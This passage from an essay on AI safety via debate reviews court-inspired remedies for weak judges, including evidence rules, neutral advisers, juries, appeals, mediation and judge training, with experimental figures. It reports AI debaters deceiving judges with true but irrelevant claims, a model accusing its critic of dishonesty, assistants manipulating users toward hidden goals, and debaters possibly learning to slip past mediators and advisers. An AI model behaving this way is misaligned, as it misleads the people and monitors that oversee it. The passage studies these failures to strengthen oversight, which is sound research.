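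About 80% of the smaller judge's cases had a different cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that the debater was right overall. A better fact-checker would fix the first problem but not this one, because here the fact-checker's answer was already correct. Marked quotations have the same weakness, since they prove that the words are in the story but not that those words settle the question.

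In a smaller test with 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. This is only weak evidence that thorough checking works, because at its error rate without any checks, the judge would have averaged fewer than one mistake in 39 debates.

### Keeping misleading arguments from the judge

*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* proposes borrowing from the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Under these rules, relevant evidence is admissible unless an exception applies, and many of the exceptions exist because jurors can misuse certain kinds of evidence. Rule 403, for instance, lets a court exclude evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Other rules restrict evidence about a person's character, statements made outside court, and attacks on a witness over past convictions or religious beliefs.

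A developer could train debaters not to use the corresponding kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees the debate. In Google's experiment, the model defending its solution learned to accuse the critic of dishonesty. A ban on character attacks would prevent that. A ban on secondhand statements might stop a debater from saying, without naming a source, that most experts agree. Both analogies are untested.

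One commenter questioned whether the rules of evidence have become better for finding the truth over time. They may have evolved to serve other purposes of the legal system, and the people who changed them may have misjudged which evidence misleads. The proposal's author replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated goal, and that the legal system mostly pursues its other goals separately, through measures such as time limits on lawsuits. Some rules of evidence do keep the truth from coming out for other reasons, such as the rule that keeps conversations between lawyers and clients secret, but courts interpret these rules narrowly. Another reader liked the proposal but warned that rules designed for deciding guilt might not suit other questions.

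The reply gives the purpose of the rules but doesn't establish whether they work. Courts get little feedback about which evidence misleads jurors. Debate researchers could get such feedback by showing their judges the same debate with and without a suspect argument.

Liu and colleagues did something close to this with rhetorical techniques. But most of their judges couldn't tell which side had used one, so a mediator would have to be much better at noticing them. A mediator could also wrongly remove the honest debater's best argument without the judge ever knowing. And if training rewards winning, debaters may learn to rephrase a forbidden argument until the mediator lets it through.

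A milder option is to tell judges what to look for. Liu and colleagues point to research on court judges that recommends checklists and structured ways of weighing several factors. They report that such measures have made decisions more consistent across judges. But judges who agree can still be wrong, and the idea is untested in AI debate.

### A neutral adviser

American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert instead of relying only on the experts the parties hire, though they rarely do. The equivalent in debate is a third model that advises the judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants researchers to study such assistants, among other methods.

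In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser that read a person's conversation with a single AI assistant and could privately warn the person about manipulation, but couldn't block any messages. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to the assistant. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. The adviser was present in half of the conditions.

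Manipulative assistants got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. The adviser, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the manipulator, Gemini 3 Flash. In simulations where models played the participants, even advisers much less capable than the manipulator reduced its success rate by about 21 percentage points on average.

The adviser also made people somewhat warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring conversations, the adviser too often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the choice. But the success rate of manipulative assistants fell by 35 points, which suggests that people mostly became better at telling the two apart, rather than just more sceptical.

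No one has tested whether this would help in a debate. The opponent already has a reason to point out manipulation, so an adviser may have less to add. The manipulators also hadn't trained against the adviser. Debaters rewarded for winning before a judge with an adviser could learn to fool both. If nobody could fool the adviser, it could judge the debates itself.

### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than a single judge. The argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. Under the theorem, as stated in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), a majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows if each juror is more likely than not to be right and jurors err independently.

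But if each juror is more likely than not to be wrong, a larger jury becomes less accurate. These are the chances that a majority is right when jurors err independently on a given question:

| Chance that each juror is right | Majority of 11 jurors | Majority of 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Even jurors who are usually right may be wrong more often than right on a few questions that most people misunderstand (the last row). If a dishonest debater steers the argument towards those questions, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

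Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, makes this argument about human juries and recommends them as a partial remedy that helps if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. This favors choosing jurors who differ in ways that matter to the question, but a developer may not know in advance which differences matter.

Carro and colleagues tested the proposal and found that weighted voting helped people, but none of the methods they tried made groups of AI judges significantly more accurate, even with more judges.

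Shared errors are a particular problem for AI juries. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge was more accurate than the panel. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed juries of three from the five best of 16 small models. The models judged whether a solution was correct after being shown the right answer. The best single judge was right about 89.6% of the time, and juries added only 0.06 percentage points. If three judges with 89% accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right almost 97% of the time.

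Larger juries can still help. *VoirDire* (2026) describes a method that calibrates AI judges before combining their scores. On six tasks that required a yes-or-no decision or a choice of the better of two answers, going from two judges to the full panel raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points. None of these AI juries faced debaters trained to exploit them, so the gains may be smaller when a debater is looking for errors that the jurors share.

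### Appeals and refusing to decide

The losing side in court can often appeal, though usually over the law rather than the facts. In debate, a developer could send doubtful cases to a better judge or a larger panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) points out that sending only the cases where the first judges disagree would miss those where the panel looks reliable because every judge accepts the same false claim. It proposes estimating how often this happens and sending risky claims to a checker with a trusted source, even if the panel agrees. This could work for facts that someone can look up, but it is untested in debate, where there may be no trusted source.

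A judge could also decline to rule. Irving and colleagues note that if people judge some debates better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they can't judge confidently. This works only if judges' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, which it was in the experiments by Carro and colleagues but not in the detective cases.

AI judges also seem more likely to pick a side than to decline. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave panels of three AI judges claims for which the evidence conflicted. In about two thirds of these cases, all three judges picked a side. When the judges had a separate option for conflicting evidence, the panel still picked a side in 27 cases from one dataset. In 13 of these, one judge noticed the conflict, but the other two outvoted it.

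In training, the developer also has to decide how to reward the debaters when the judge declines to pick a winner. If the reward is higher than for losing, a dishonest debater with a weak case has a reason to confuse the judge. Counting these debates as losses for the debater that proposed the answer would remove its reason to confuse the judge, but would give its opponent one.

### Letting the debaters resolve the dispute

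Mediators help people in a dispute reach an agreement instead of deciding who is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, applied this to AI. Two models start with different answers, and then:

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise, step or smaller question that they disagree about.
2. Each reconsiders its answer with the crux in mind, and either keeps it or adopts the other's.
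3. Each writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from science and other subjects. They used only questions where the two models had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B, answered only about 20% correctly on their own. In a third arrangement, double consultancy, the judge read arguments from both models, but neither model saw the other's.

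| Models | Stronger model alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. Debate did very badly, since choosing at random between the two models' answers would have been right half the time.

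But a judge who always trusted the stronger model would have done slightly better on average than disagreement resolution. To check whether one model was simply giving in to the stronger one, Jiang and colleagues also selected questions so that each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with average accuracy of about 59% against 42%. So the exchange itself seems to help models find the right answer, at least for some pairs. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude usually settled on the wrong answer, with accuracy of only about 35%.

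The judge had very little influence on the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted all but two of 607 agreements. As a result, more than a third of the questions ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer and the judge accepting it. The judge's small role also explains why the method helped the weakest judges most. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate because they can learn from a disagreement, which this method usually removes before the judge sees it.

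Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable if a model is dishonest. I think disagreement resolution could be more vulnerable, because once the models agree on a false answer, neither has a reason to keep objecting to it. Jiang and colleagues also didn't use disagreement resolution for training. If the reward depended on the judge accepting the answer, the two models could learn to agree quickly on anything that sounded plausible.

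A safer version might keep only the first step. English courts can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, but each side still argues its case afterward. Debaters could likewise agree on the crux and then argue about it before the judge, though this is untested.

### Training the judge

All the remedies so far leave the judge unchanged. An experiment published in August 2026 tested what happens if the judge learns too, in a new version of the 2018 game with hidden pixels. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge, a small image classifier, could see only four. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to make the judge doubt the first agent's answer. The agents were programs that calculated their best moves against the judge.

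One kind of judge had practiced on images with random cells uncovered and then stayed the same. The other kept learning the right answers from the cells that the agents chose to show it. The experimenters measured how often the first agent's answer was correct:

| Images and judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fixed judge | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Handwritten digits, trained judge | 94.4% | 93.4% to 94.1% |
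| Altered pictures of clothing, fixed judge | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Altered pictures of clothing, trained judge | 75.5% | 75.4% to 76.2% |

The ranges cover three scoring rules. The agents also searched fewer moves in the experiments with trained judges, so the safest comparisons are within each row.

Debate was better by 5 to 23 points across six sets of images when the judge was fixed. This advantage disappeared when the judge had learned how the agents behave. The experimenters conclude that the opponent had mainly stopped the first agent from showing rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. Once the judge had learned not to be fooled by these, the opponent added little. Even with the fixed judge, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than a method with no contest, which averaged the judge's guesses over every possible set of four cells.

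Nearly all the other debate experiments used judges without much training, so some of debate's lead over consultancy may come from making up for the judge's inexperience. Practice might help human judges too, as Irving and colleagues suggest.

However, the result may not carry over to debates in words. A judge can learn quite a lot about a picture from four random cells, but can rarely answer a question about a book from four random lines. The agents also couldn't explain anything, and if the judge lacks ability rather than information, debate probably helps most through explanations. Training the judge requires known answers, which a developer won't have for the questions that matter most, so the judge would have to learn on easier questions and then handle harder ones.

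The experiment also suggests that equal debaters may not always be best. With a fixed judge, the first agent's answers became slightly more accurate for almost every set of images when its opponent was stronger, but the judge found the visible cells harder to interpret. A stronger opponent could therefore be useful if a developer keeps only the first agent's answer and discards the debate.

### The remedies compared

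| Remedy, with its court counterpart | Gap it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and computing for both sides (equal funding) | Between advocates | Fairly strong against large mismatches | Both copies can share a mistake or miss a hidden flaw |
| Same source material (disclosure duties) | Between advocates | Common in experiments, but its own effect is unclear | Debaters can hide the drafts they discard |
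| Swapping sides and speaking order (no close counterpart) | Between advocates | Good, because position can affect verdicts | Adds no information and doubles the cost |
| Word limits (limits on written arguments) | Between advocates | Moderate | Can cut off the explanation of a subtle error |
| Marked quotations (authenticated exhibits) | Between advocates and judge | Good results, but their own effect is unclear | A genuine quotation may not settle the question |
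| A few fact-checks (no close counterpart) | Between advocates and judge | One experiment, in which they did harm | A true but irrelevant statement can win the judge over |
| Removing misleading arguments (rules of evidence) | Between advocates and judge | Untested analogy | The mediator may remove good arguments |
| Checklists (structured decisions by court judges) | Between advocates and judge | Untested in debate | Can make judges consistent without making them right |
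| Neutral adviser (court-appointed expert) | Between advocates and judge | Good against a single manipulator, untested in debate | False alarms, and debaters may learn to fool the adviser |
| Several judges (juries) | Between advocates and judge | Promising for people, mixed for AI models | Shared errors |
| Second look when judges disagree (appeal) | Between advocates and judge | Untested in debate | Misses unanimous mistakes |
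| Declining to rule (a jury that can't agree) | Between advocates and judge | Mixed | Can reward confusion, and AI judges rarely decline |
| Disagreement resolution (mediation) | Between advocates and judge | Moderate, with models that try to be honest | Models agree on a wrong answer and the judge accepts it |
| Training the judge (instruction and experience) | Between advocates and judge | One experiment with images | Needs questions with known answers |
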